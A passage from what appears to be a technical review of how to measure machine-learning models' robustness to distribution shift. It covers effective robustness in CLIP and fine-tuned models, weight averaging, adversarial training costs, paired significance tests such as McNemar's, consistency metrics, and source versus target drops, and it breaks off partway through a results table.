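The result fits both explanations of a small drop, robustness and a weaker system. The half-tuned model loses fewer points than the model trained from scratch with the same original score, so a lower original score can't explain the difference. But the half-tuned model scores lower on both tests than it does once fully fine-tuned, and its advantage disappears as it improves. Finishing the fine-tuning is therefore the better choice for someone who needs the highest score on the shifted test.

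A model that kept its advantage at high original accuracy would help distinguish robustness from weakness. Andreassen and colleagues tried to produce one by mixing pre-training images into the fine-tuning data, keeping the original class labels, and varying the difficulty of the training examples. The first method preserved old skills. A network fine-tuned to 92% on CIFAR-10 still scored 63% on ImageNet, compared with 39% without the mixing. But none of the three methods preserved effective robustness.

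A second original test set, drawn from the pre-training data, would also help. Without one, part of the half-tuned models' advantage may come from the choice of test set, as it did for CLIP.

The peak rose as Andreassen and colleagues pre-trained on larger random portions of JFT, then levelled off, perhaps because they kept the number of training steps fixed. It was also higher after pre-training on larger and more varied collections. An extra round of training on the narrower ImageNet, before the final fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, lowered the peak by about one point. Compared with fine-tuning on 5,000 random CIFAR-10 pictures, fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest raised effective robustness but lowered final accuracy.

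The half-tuned models also differed from ordinary ones in which pictures they got right. Every standard model misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test pictures. One pre-trained model, stopped at its peak, got 237 of these right, or about 10%. Guessing among 1,000 classes would get two or three right. A model that was only a weaker version of the others should rarely succeed where they all fail. But the 237 pictures belong to the original test set, so they suggest different skills but don't directly show resistance to the shift. Andreassen and colleagues inspected them and found no common pattern.

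### Question answering with few or many examples

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 350 language models on 16 datasets. SQuAD, whose questions are about Wikipedia passages, provided the original data. The other 15 datasets ranged from Amazon reviews to medical articles. The score was F1, which here gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one.

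Fully fine-tuned models had the highest SQuAD scores. Zero-shot models are given no SQuAD examples, and in-context models are given a few in their input but keep their weights unchanged. Both kinds did better on the shifted data than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. The best fine-tuned model was more than 10 points ahead of the best in-context model on SQuAD, but the two scored about the same on the shifted data, so the in-context model's smaller drop came almost entirely from its lower SQuAD score. According to the trend, however, a fine-tuned model with that lower SQuAD score would do worse on the shifted data than the in-context model did.

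These models also differ in size and pre-training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. In a more controlled test on the same GPT models, increasing the number of fine-tuning examples from 16 to 1,024 raised the SQuAD score and lowered effective robustness. This resembles the second half of the image classifiers' path, where further fine-tuning gradually removes an advantage from pre-training.

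Most zero-shot and in-context models lacked this advantage on SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results. Models trained with RXF and FreeLB, two methods designed to improve robustness, also stayed on the ordinary trend.

*Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) varied the amount of training data to compare two ways of fine-tuning RoBERTa-base. The usual way adds a new output layer, while the alternative has the model fill in a prompt. At equal accuracy on unaltered questions, the prompt-based models did better on questions altered to mislead them. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found across 14 datasets that models needing less data to reach a given accuracy on unshifted data sometimes did better under shift and sometimes worse.

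### Which part of CLIP's training matters

CLIP differs from ordinary ImageNet models in several ways, any of which might explain its smaller drops. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five: the amount of training data, its source, the training captions, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive objective, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. They concentrated on the last four because using less data from the same source doesn't change effective robustness.

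To test the captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with class labels. Both models followed roughly the same trend, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with the text-processing part of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

They next removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset that does make CLIP more robust. They first trained a model on the images alone, then trained it to classify about 1.7 million of them, using class names that appeared in the captions as labels.

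| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet (%) | Average shifted (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with captions | 37.9 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| Pictures first, then class labels | 35.7 | 18.8 | 16.9 |

The second model's accuracy drops 1.1 points less, but the model is less accurate on both tests. Fang and colleagues judged the two models' effective robustness to be similar, so the smaller drop is not evidence that removing the captions helped. Both models were above the trend for ImageNet-trained models. Contrastive training on ImageNet alone produced little or no effective robustness.

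In over a hundred tests of a trained CLIP model, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate. The gain was misleading, since Fang and colleagues could reproduce it by mixing the model's answers with random guesses.

This works because the trend line bends when plotted in raw accuracy. On the ImageNetV2 line given above, an ordinary model with 80% original accuracy scores 68.8% on the shifted data. If half of its answers are replaced with random guesses, it scores about 40.1% on the original data and 34.4% on the shifted data. Its drop halves from 11.2 points to 5.6, and because the line predicts only 29.7% for a model that starts at 40.1%, it gains 4.7 points of effective robustness. A system can therefore also gain effective robustness by becoming weaker. The models trained from scratch are important to Andreassen and colleagues' experiment because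 they show that being only partly trained doesn't in itself put a model above the line.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the source of the training data is the main cause of CLIP's robustness. The dispute over CLIP's original test set affects this conclusion but not the caption experiments, because both models in those experiments learned from the same pictures. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) similarly found that pre-training data determined how language models' prediction error on one dataset related to their error on another, while model size, architecture and training settings had little effect.

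CLIP's small drops aren't always a sign of robustness, because CLIP can be close to guessing on both the original and the shifted data. For Camelyon17's tissue slides, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports that CLIP without fine-tuning scored 50.48% on the original data and 51.55% on the shifted data.

### Averaging the weights of two models

With the weight-averaging method WiSE-FT, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, kept some of the advantage at high accuracy. They combined the weights of the zero-shot model, θ₀, with those of the fine-tuned model, θ₁:

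θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

At α = 0 this is the zero-shot model, and at α = 1 the fine-tuned one. The table shows one large CLIP model. The shifted score is the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. (The drops are calculated from the published scores, and the last column also uses Andreassen and colleagues' line.)

| Model | ImageNet (%) | Average shifted (%) | Drop (points) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
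|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | 3.2 | +5.8 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 | 17.6 | −0.1 |
| Average of these two, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 9.9 | +1.8 |
| Only last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 | 12.6 | +0.3 |
| Average with zero-shot, α = 0.5 | 83.7 | 75.9 | 7.8 | +2.8 |

Averaging after fine-tuning all layers raised the original score by 0.6 points and the shifted score by 8.3. The drop therefore shrank entirely because the shifted score improved, not because the model became weaker. A general gain in skill doesn't explain the result either. On ImageNetV2, the trend line predicts a gain of about 0.8 points from the higher original score, but the actual gain was 2.7.

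The averaged model is also more accurate than the zero-shot model on both tests, although the zero-shot model has the smallest drop in the table and the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Ranking these two models by either measure would therefore put the less accurate one first.

When only the last layer was fine-tuned, averaging lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the original data and raised it by 3.3 points on the shifted data. Weakening a model wouldn't produce that gain on the shifted data where the two accuracies normally rise together.

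Choosing at random between the zero-shot and the fully fine-tuned model for each picture would give about 81.4% accuracy on the original data and 71.0% on the shifted data. The averaged model scored more than 5 points higher on both. Wortsman and colleagues examined the last-layer version, where averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, and the zero-shot model was more confident under shift. When the two disagreed on the shifted data, the zero-shot answer prevailed more often, except on ImageNetV2.

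The gain from averaging a model before and after fine-tuning depends on the starting model having useful skills that fine-tuning damages. In a single training run on one collection of bird pictures, *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that averaging raised the score on that collection slightly, from 91.1% to 91.5%, and the score on a separate, held-out collection from 71.6% to 82.3%. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) found no such benefit in a speech-recognition experiment, because the starting model was already as narrowly specialised as the fine-tuned one.

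### What adversarial training costs

Adversarially trained models were more robust than expected on video frames but less accurate than an ordinary model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much accuracy such models lose on unaltered pictures by comparing 186 of them with several ordinary baselines. The last three columns show the average difference in percentage points.

| Pictures and type of attack | Unaltered (%) | Attacked (%) | Against best ordinary model | Against median ordinary model | Against same architecture |
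|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small change to any pixel | 87.5 | 53.4 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, limited total change | 91.8 | 76.4 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, small change to any pixel | 66.6 | 32.1 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, small change to any pixel | 73.1 | 46.7 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 |

On ImageNet, the adversarially trained model is 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but the gap is less than half as large when the ordinary model has the same architecture. The best model may have a better design or more training data, so the same-architecture comparison in the last column is the fairest estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy. The ordinary scores come from published results with different training settings, so this isn't a controlled experiment.

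The last column covers only the 90 models with a published score for the same architecture. Bunzel also gives averages that use a related architecture where there is no exact match. For CIFAR-100, that raises the average loss of accuracy from 14.0 to 17.5 points, but at least one of the substitute scores seems to be wrong. The most robust CIFAR-100 model scores 75.13%, supposedly 20.21 points below its substitute. That would put the substitute at 95.34%, exactly the score Bunzel gives for that network on CIFAR-10, an easier test.

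In the first row, adversarially trained models lose 34 points under attack. An ordinary network starts about 8 points higher and typically ends close to zero, so its drop is about 61 points larger. The adversarially trained models' lower original score accounts for about 8 of those 61 points, and their higher score under attack accounts for the other 53. Adversarial training therefore protects against these attacks, but it makes models less accurate on unaltered pictures.

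### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments on language models often compare supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers that the model produces itself. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods when they reached the same performance on a new task, and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. Forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's. Although the study matched performance, it measured the loss of other skills rather than the drop on a shifted version of the same task.

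Other experiments track original and shifted accuracy without matching them. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that original accuracy kept rising during supervised fine-tuning, while shifted accuracy peaked early, in one case a fifth of the way through, and then fell. Stopping at that peak therefore gives higher shifted accuracy and a smaller drop than training to the end. In Andreassen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, both accuracies were still rising as effective robustness disappeared.

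*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning after the supervised stage restored shifted accuracy but somewhat reduced original accuracy. The best shifted accuracy had already occurred at an earlier supervised checkpoint, so the recovery does not by itself show that reinforcement learning makes models robust. A fair test should compare the reinforcement learning result with that checkpoint as well as the final supervised one.

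*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) removed the hardest examples from the supervised training of a model that handles images and text. In the 7-billion-parameter version, this raised average accuracy on shifted data by up to 4.48 points over ordinary supervised training and put it 2.62 points ahead of reinforcement learning, while accuracy on the original data stayed high. So reinforcement learning's advantage may come partly from which examples it effectively learns from.

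*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) comes closer to a matched design. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning produced comparable mathematical ability when they used the same number of question prompts. The paper's theoretical analysis suggests that reinforcement learning helps with unfamiliar prompts because the model learns a more balanced range of answers. Comparable scores may still differ, however, and it is hard to find published experiments from 2025 or 2026 that compare language models with exactly equal original accuracy on a shifted version of the same task.

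### What equal scores can hide

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the same CLIP model for ten passes through the data at two learning rates. The resulting scores differed by only 0.3 points on the original distribution but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. A researcher who compared two training methods with one run each could therefore mistake an effect of the learning rate for an effect of the method. Running each method several times with different settings would make this less likely.

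Early stopping also changes what a model has learned. The model may know the common patterns in the data but not the rare ones, or still have pre-trained skills that later training would overwrite. Its drop may therefore differ from that of a model weakened in another way. Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models stayed on one line however they were weakened, but the choice of method can make a large difference for pre-trained models. A researcher can check by weakening the stronger system in two ways, such as shorter training and fewer examples, and seeing whether both give the same shifted score.

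A system can also have the same average accuracy in two conditions while answering different questions correctly. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave four models the same 433 questions in Persian and English and found no significant difference in accuracy between the languages. Yet each model answered between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions correctly in only one language. These differences favored each language about equally often, so they almost cancelled out in the average.

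## Paired tests on the same items

Researchers often create shifted data by altering the original items, for instance by rewording every question. Each altered item can then be paired with its original, and a paired test compares a system's two outcomes within each pair instead of its average scores on the original and altered items. This test can show that one system's drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but showing that one system dropped more than another takes a different calculation.

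### McNemar's test

Suppose system X answers 1,000 questions in their original wording and again in an altered wording, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. McNemar's test starts from a table that sorts the questions by whether X answered each version correctly.

| System X | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the change | 650 | 150 |
| Wrong before the change | 50 | 150 |

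X lost 150 questions and gained 50, a net loss of 100 questions, or 10 points. The other 800 had the same outcome both times and don't affect the drop. If the altered wording were no harder, losses and gains would be equally likely, and the 200 changed outcomes would split roughly evenly. The test measures how far the split is from even:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here *b* is the number of questions lost and *c* the number gained. For X, χ² is 100² / 200 = 50. Luck alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so X's drop is almost certainly real.

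A weaker system, Y, falls from 60% to 55% on the same questions. It loses 120 correct answers and gains 70, so χ² is 50² / 190 = 13.2, and its drop is also significant. But each test uses only one system's answers, so the two results don't show whether X dropped more than Y.

Comparing the two χ² values doesn't show whether the smaller drop reflects robustness, because χ² grows with the number of questions. With 10,000 questions in the same proportions, X's χ² would be 500, but its drop would still be 10 points.

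### When only one of two drops is significant

With 100 questions in the same proportions, X loses 15 and gains 5, so χ² is 5.0 and the drop is still significant. Y loses 12 and gains 7, so χ² is 1.3 and its drop is no longer significant. Y's drop is 5 points in both tests, but with 100 questions its 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 3.5 points to a loss of 13.5. That range includes both no drop and a drop as large as X's, so these results don't show that the new wording harms X but not Y.

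*Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports results that could lead readers to make this mistake. The researchers added one word to each of 900 questions on school science, arithmetic and academic subjects, and tested seven language models. The models could answer with only one token (a word or part of a word). Some of the added words were polite, some insulting, and some random, such as "banana". The table shows the results for two of the models with random words.

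| Model | Original (%) | With a random word (%) | Drop (points) | Relative drop | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.72 | 60.28 | 4.44 | 6.87% | 5.40 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11.11 | 10.00 | 1.11 | 10.00% | 1.46 |

The last column comes from a paired t-test, which gives nearly the same result as McNemar's test when every outcome is either right or wrong. A value above about 1.96 is significant. GPT-5-nano's drop is therefore significant and LLaMA-3.2-1B's is not, although LLaMA-3.2-1B lost a larger share of its score.

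The t-values can also show the smallest drop each test could have detected. Dividing each drop by its t-value gives a standard error of 0.82 points for GPT-5-nano and 0.76 for LLaMA-3.2-1B. To be significant, a drop would have to be at least about 1.6 points for GPT-5-nano (2.5% of its score) and 1.5 points for LLaMA-3.2-1B (13% of its score). A 10% relative drop would therefore have been significant for GPT-5-nano but not for LLaMA-3.2-1B.

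### Testing the difference between two drops

The right test uses both systems' changes on every item. Count a system's change as 1 if it lost the item, −1 if it gained the item and 0 if the outcome stayed the same. Then subtract Y's change from X's:

dᵢ = (X's change on item i) − (Y's change on item i)

The average of these differences is exactly X's drop minus Y's drop. Its standard error is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of items. For X and Y, the 1,000 differences might look like this:

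| Difference | What happened | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | X lost the item and Y gained it | 12 |
| 1 | X lost it and Y stayed the same, or X stayed the same and Y gained it | 164 |
| 0 | Both changed in the same way, or neither changed | 692 |
| −1 | Y lost it and X stayed the same, or Y stayed the same and X gained it | 126 |
| −2 | Y lost the item and X gained it | 6 |

The average is 0.05, the 5-point difference between drops of 10 and 5. The standard deviation is 0.6, so the standard error is 0.6/√1,000 = 0.019, or 1.9 points. The difference is 2.6 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 8.7 points. X lost more points than Y, though perhaps only slightly more.

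With 100 questions, the standard error would be 6 points, so a 5-point difference could easily be luck, even though X's drop is significant and Y's isn't. With the same standard deviation, a researcher would need 3,600 questions for a 2-point difference to be two standard errors from zero.

Comparing the two systems item by item reduces *s* most when they lose the same items, because those losses cancel out. X and Y share few losses, so the reduction here is slight. If their changes had been unrelated, *s* would have been 0.61.

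Shimgekar and colleagues report tests for one model at a time, but their t-values allow a rough version of this test. If the two models' changes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(0.82² + 0.76²) = 1.12 points. GPT-5-nano's drop is 3.33 points larger than LLaMA-3.2-1B's, or 3.0 standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

That result holds only when the drop is measured in points. LLaMA-3.2-1B had the larger relative drop, 10% against 6.9%, but the standard error of that difference is about 7 percentage points, so the data can't establish which model lost the larger share. The test rules out luck as an explanation but doesn't determine which of the five measures of robustness to use. To test a measure other than the drop, a researcher can draw items at random with replacement, recalculate the measure for both systems, and repeat this a few thousand times to see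 how much the difference varies.

The average also combines questions on which the models' scores could fall by very different amounts. On the arithmetic questions, LLaMA-3.2-1B scored 2.7% and rose to 3.8% with random words. The published averages imply that on the academic questions it fell from about 11% to 7%, losing more than a third of its score, while GPT-5-nano fell from about 63% to 52%, losing a sixth. LLaMA-3.2-1B's small overall drop is therefore partly due to the arithmetic questions, on which its score could hardly fall.

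The one-token limit also matters. When Shimgekar and colleagues let the models answer freely, the added words had smaller effects, and most were not significant.

Sometimes the shifted set consists of entirely different items, such as pictures from new cameras, so no item has a partner. Both systems still face the same items within each set. The calculation then starts from the gap between the systems:

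difference between drops = (average gap on original items) − (average gap on shifted items)

standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the item-by-item gaps between X and Y in the two sets, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of items. X leads Y by 20 points on the original data and by 15 on the shifted data, so the difference between the leads is again 5 points. Suppose exactly one of the two systems is right on 36% of the original items and on 45% of the shifted ones. The standard deviations are then 0.57 and 0.65. With 1,000 items in each set, the standard error is 2.7 points, and the 5-point difference is no longer significant.

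All these formulas treat items as independent. If a test contains several altered versions of each question, or many pictures from each camera, the researcher should first average the differences within each question or camera and treat each average as one item. Otherwise the standard error will usually be too small.

### Keeping only the items a system first got right

Another design counts only the items that a system got right before the shift. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, for example, Durgule (2026) attacked 3,000 pictures per model that the model had classified correctly. This ensures that every item is one the system could newly get wrong. But it gives each system a different set of items, and it ignores items that a system gets right only after the shift. X lost 150 of the 800 questions it first got right, or 18.8%, and Y lost 120 of 600, or 20%. By this measure, Y looks slightly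 less robust than X, although its overall drop is half as large.

Counting only the items a system first got right makes weak systems look fragile, because more of their right answers are right by chance. Suppose two systems take a test with four answer options. The weaker reliably answers 20% of the questions, the stronger reliably answers 80%, and both pick at random on the rest, so they score 40% and 85%. A harmless rewording doesn't affect the reliable answers but makes both systems pick again on the others. Their scores stay the same, but half of the weaker system's original right answers were right by chance, and three quarters of those are now wrong. It therefore loses 37.5% of the items it first got right, while the stronger system loses 4.4%.

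Easy items have the opposite effect. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and a shift makes every system fail 5% of the easy items and 30% of the hard items it had solved. A system that had solved only the easy items loses 5% of its correct answers, while one that had solved everything loses 17.5%. The weaker system looks more robust, although the shift affects both equally on each kind of item. Since real tests contain both guesses and easy items, the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

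Comparing the systems only on items that both solved controls for difficulty, because both then face the same items, but it does little to correct for lucky guesses. In the guessing example, if the stronger system knows everything the weaker one knows, the weaker system still loses 34% of the shared items after the harmless rewording, while the stronger one loses 3%. The shared items are also mostly easy, so the result may not apply to hard ones.

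Repeated sampling reduces the effect of lucky guesses. The researcher asks every question several times, before and after the shift, and keeps the items that the system reliably gets right. A system guessing among four options has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting a question right eight times out of eight. But repetition doesn't expose a model that always picks option B, because it will be right every time B is correct. The researcher would have to shuffle the options to notice. Repeated sampling doesn't equalise difficulty either, so the best design also restricts the comparison to shared items.

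Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, used both methods, though separately. They collected 50 true mathematical theorems and reworded each in about six ways, for a total of 366 statements including the originals. Nine language models then judged whether each statement was true. All nine accepted the original wording of 43 theorems. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected at least one rewording for 41.9% of these, and DeepSeek V3 for 4.7%. In a larger edition with 103 theorems and 760 statements, all nine models accepted the original wording of 84 theorems, and the rejection rates were 41.7% and 9.5%. The larger edition includes the original 50 theorems, so it isn't a fully separate test.

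A guess between two possible answers is right half the time, so Thomas and Thomas sampled each answer eight times to reduce the effect of luck. They used all the theorems that a given model had accepted in the original wording. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 35.4% of these theorems had a rewording that the model got right at most a quarter of the time, compared with 4.0% for DeepSeek V3. The confidence intervals (22.9% to 50.0% and 0% to 10%) don't overlap, so random guessing can't account for the difference.

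A tendency to answer "false" when the wording is unfamiliar might still explain part of this result. It would produce the imbalance that appeared when Thomas and Thomas wrote false versions of the theorems. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected a rewording of 39.6% of the true theorems it had first accepted, but wrongly accepted a rewording of only 14.6% of the false ones it had first rejected.

### Consistency and accuracy

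Item-by-item results can also be used to measure consistency, which is how often a system's answer or its correctness stays the same across versions of an item. Several studies from 2026 find that more accurate models are more consistent. Part of that relationship comes from how the studies define consistency.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, tested nine openly available language models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They asked each question in 24 ways, varying the wording, the number of worked examples, random noise in the text, and the randomness of the model's answers. A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across model-dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness comes mainly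 from mastering a task, and suggest that researchers may need to measure it less.

They compared this consistency with a random baseline, which assumes that a model with accuracy *a* has that same chance of being right in each version, independently of the others. It would then be right in all 24 with probability *a*²⁴, which is 48% for an accuracy of 97% and less than 1% for an accuracy of 80%. On film reviews, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, the measured consistency was 81% to 94%, far above the baseline.

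This baseline is easy to beat, however, because it assumes that all questions are equally hard. A model could get the same 90% of the questions right every time, while the baseline predicts that it would be consistently right on only 8%. The comparison therefore shows that some questions are reliably easy for models, which is a much weaker claim than that accuracy produces robustness.

The correlation is also partly built in, because the share of questions that a model gets right in all 24 versions can't exceed its average accuracy. A model with low accuracy can be highly consistent only by repeating wrong answers. The datasets differ more than the models do, with average accuracy ranging from 45% on graduate-level science questions to 97% on the film reviews, so much of the 92.4% reflects the difference between hard and easy datasets.

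Comparing models with equal accuracy on the same dataset gives better evidence about robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78% of the questions and gpt-oss-20b on 56%.

A further problem is that a model counts as fully robust on a question if it makes the same mistake 24 times. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted only consistent successes. But they also drew on an older benchmark of questions about tables, which defines robustness as one minus the average range of a model's scores on each question. A model that fails every version of every question therefore has a robustness of 1. On the benchmark's financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness of 14 models, 0.63, but an accuracy of only 0.04. The most accurate model,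 Gemini 1.5 Pro, had an accuracy of 0.47 and a robustness of 0.59.

*FormInv* avoids this by requiring correct answers. DeepSeek V3, which was 96.4% accurate, answered every version correctly for 82% of the 50 theorems. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was 86.0% accurate, did so for 50%. Thomas and Thomas point out that most of this 32-point gap follows arithmetically from the difference in accuracy. If errors were independent, a model with 96.4% accuracy would get all seven versions right 77% of the time, and one with 86% accuracy would do so 35% of the time. When they shuffled each model's right and wrong answers among the statements, the gap across models grew to 40 points.

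The restricted measure, the share of initially accepted theorems with a rejected rewording, avoids most of that arithmetic. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.57 on the 50 theorems and −0.59 on the 103, so more accurate models tended to change fewer answers. But with nine models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.7 in size to be significant, so the evidence for a general trend is modest. The evidence that Claude Haiku 4.5 differs from the other models is much stronger.

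Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, took another approach and divided the variance in a model's results into two parts. They altered multiple-choice questions in many ways, including typos, extra spaces and paraphrases. Let *pᵢ* be the share of versions of question *i* that the model gets right, and *a* its average accuracy over all versions. Then

a(1 − a) = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

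The variance of *pᵢ* measures item difficulty, because it is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) measures prompt sensitivity, because it is large when the outcome depends on the version. Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as prompt sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. Brittleness was roughly half for most of the openly available models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These figures are upper limits, because each version was run only once and random variation in the answers also counts as prompt sensitivity.

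The total, *a*(1 − *a*), depends only on accuracy. It is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%, so a very accurate model has little variance of either kind. Dividing by the total makes brittleness depend on accuracy in another way. Suppose two models each answer half the versions correctly on 10% of questions and are completely stable on the rest. Prompt sensitivity is then 0.025 for both, but brittleness is 0.025/0.24, or 10%, for a model with 60% accuracy and 0.025/0.09, or 28%, for one with 90% accuracy.

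A system that makes a new random guess each time has the same *pᵢ* on every question, so all its variance is prompt sensitivity. Its brittleness is therefore 100%, the worst possible score, even though its expected drop is zero.

### Why a stronger system can be more consistent and lose more points

When Kostić and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, stronger models lost more points than weaker ones. This is compatible with the finding that accurate models are more consistent, because a drop is the number of answers that become wrong minus the number that become right, while inconsistency counts both kinds of change. Weak systems can change many answers in both directions and end up with nearly the same score.

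For example, suppose a rewording leaves each of the two guessing systems unable to solve a tenth of the items it could solve before, and each makes a new guess on every item it can't solve.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before (%) | 40.0 | 85.0 |
| Accuracy after (%) | 38.5 | 79.0 |
| Drop (points) | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Items lost (%) | 16.5 | 9.8 |
| Items gained (%) | 15.0 | 3.8 |
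| Items that changed either way (%) | 31.5 | 13.5 |
| Share of initially right items lost | 41% | 11% |
| Share retained above chance | 90% | 90% |

The stronger system loses four times as many points as the weaker one, but fewer than half as many of its outcomes change. It therefore looks less robust when judged by its drop and more robust when judged by its consistency, although the rewording affected both systems' knowledge equally. Real models may guess in a fixed way instead of afresh each time, in which case the weaker system would change fewer answers than in the table.

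Broken items can also widen the gap in points, and they may have affected the synonym test. Thomas and Thomas checked 15 rewordings that changed a logical connective, such as "if and only if", and found that seven had altered the meaning. To find such cases, they flagged rewordings that at least six of the nine models got wrong after getting the original right, and excluded those from their restricted measure. Romanou and colleagues had a language model check 2,400 altered questions, and it classified 99.8% as still containing everything needed for the answer.

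Two models can lose the same number of points from different starting scores. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues found that typos lowered GPT-5's average accuracy from 73.97% to 64.65% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 43.48% to 34.16%, a drop of 9.32 points for both. Llama-3.1-8B lost a larger share of its original score (21%, against 13% for GPT-5), but GPT-5's errors rose by a larger percentage (36%, against 16%). They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its usual performance may be better. Publishing how many items each model newly got wrong and newly got right would show whether one was less stable despite the equal drops.

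## Training and testing on several data conditions

A system may score lower on shifted data because its training didn't prepare it for that data, or because the new items are harder for every system. Researchers can't tell which by testing one trained system on both the original and the shifted data. They also need to train a second copy of the system on shifted data and compare the two copies on the shifted test items.

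### Source drop and target drop

The source is the distribution that supplies the training data, and the target is the one the system meets later. Training one copy of a model on each and testing both copies on both gives four scores. In this invented example, the target is simply harder:

| | Tested on source (%) | Tested on target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on source | 90 | 75 |
| Trained on target | 90 | 75 |

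Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, define two drops from such scores. Let SS be the source-trained copy's score on source data, ST its score on target data, and TT the target-trained copy's score on target data. Then

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

The source drop is the ordinary drop of the earlier sections. Subtracting one line from the other removes ST:

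source drop − target drop = SS − TT

The right-hand side is the difference between the two same-domain scores, and it estimates how much harder the target is than the source for a model trained on the domain it's tested on. In the example, the source drop is 15 points and the target drop is zero, so training the model on the target wouldn't have recovered any of the 15 points.

The fourth score, TS, is the target-trained copy's score on source data, which is needed to measure the shift in the opposite direction. Averaged over both directions, the source drop and the target drop both equal (SS + TT − ST − TS) / 2, because the difference in difficulty between source and target data counts once as a loss and once as a gain, and so cancels out.

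The hypothetical model A falls from 80% to 75%, and B falls from 90% to 76%. These four scores alone don't show how much each model depends on matching training data. If target-trained copies of A and B score 76% and 77% on the target, both target drops are 1 point, and the harder target accounts for 4 of A's 5 lost points and 13 of B's 14. If B's target-trained copy instead scores 88%, B's target drop is 12 points, and B depends far more on matching training data than A does.

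The target drop corrects for difficulty but not for weakness. A system that guesses at random scores at chance level whatever its training data, so its target drop is zero. A model too simple to learn from either distribution also has a target drop of zero. Readers still need ST to judge whether the system is any good.

### 14,000 shifts between kinds of text

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops on seven language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews, answering questions and summarising Reddit posts. Each task had five or six domains (for sentiment, these included book, game and airline reviews), with similar amounts of labelled data in each. They tested 21 models on more than 14,000 shifts, fine-tuning 12 of the models on one domain at a time. The other nine, including GPT-4, were few-shot models, which only receive a few worked examples in their input. For these, a shift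 means the examples come from a different domain than the test item.

The table shows two large fine-tuned models, T5-L for writing questions and RoBERTa-L for the other tasks.

| Task | Same domain | Other domain | Average drop | Largest source drop | Largest target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding opinions about product features | 73.3 | 49.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
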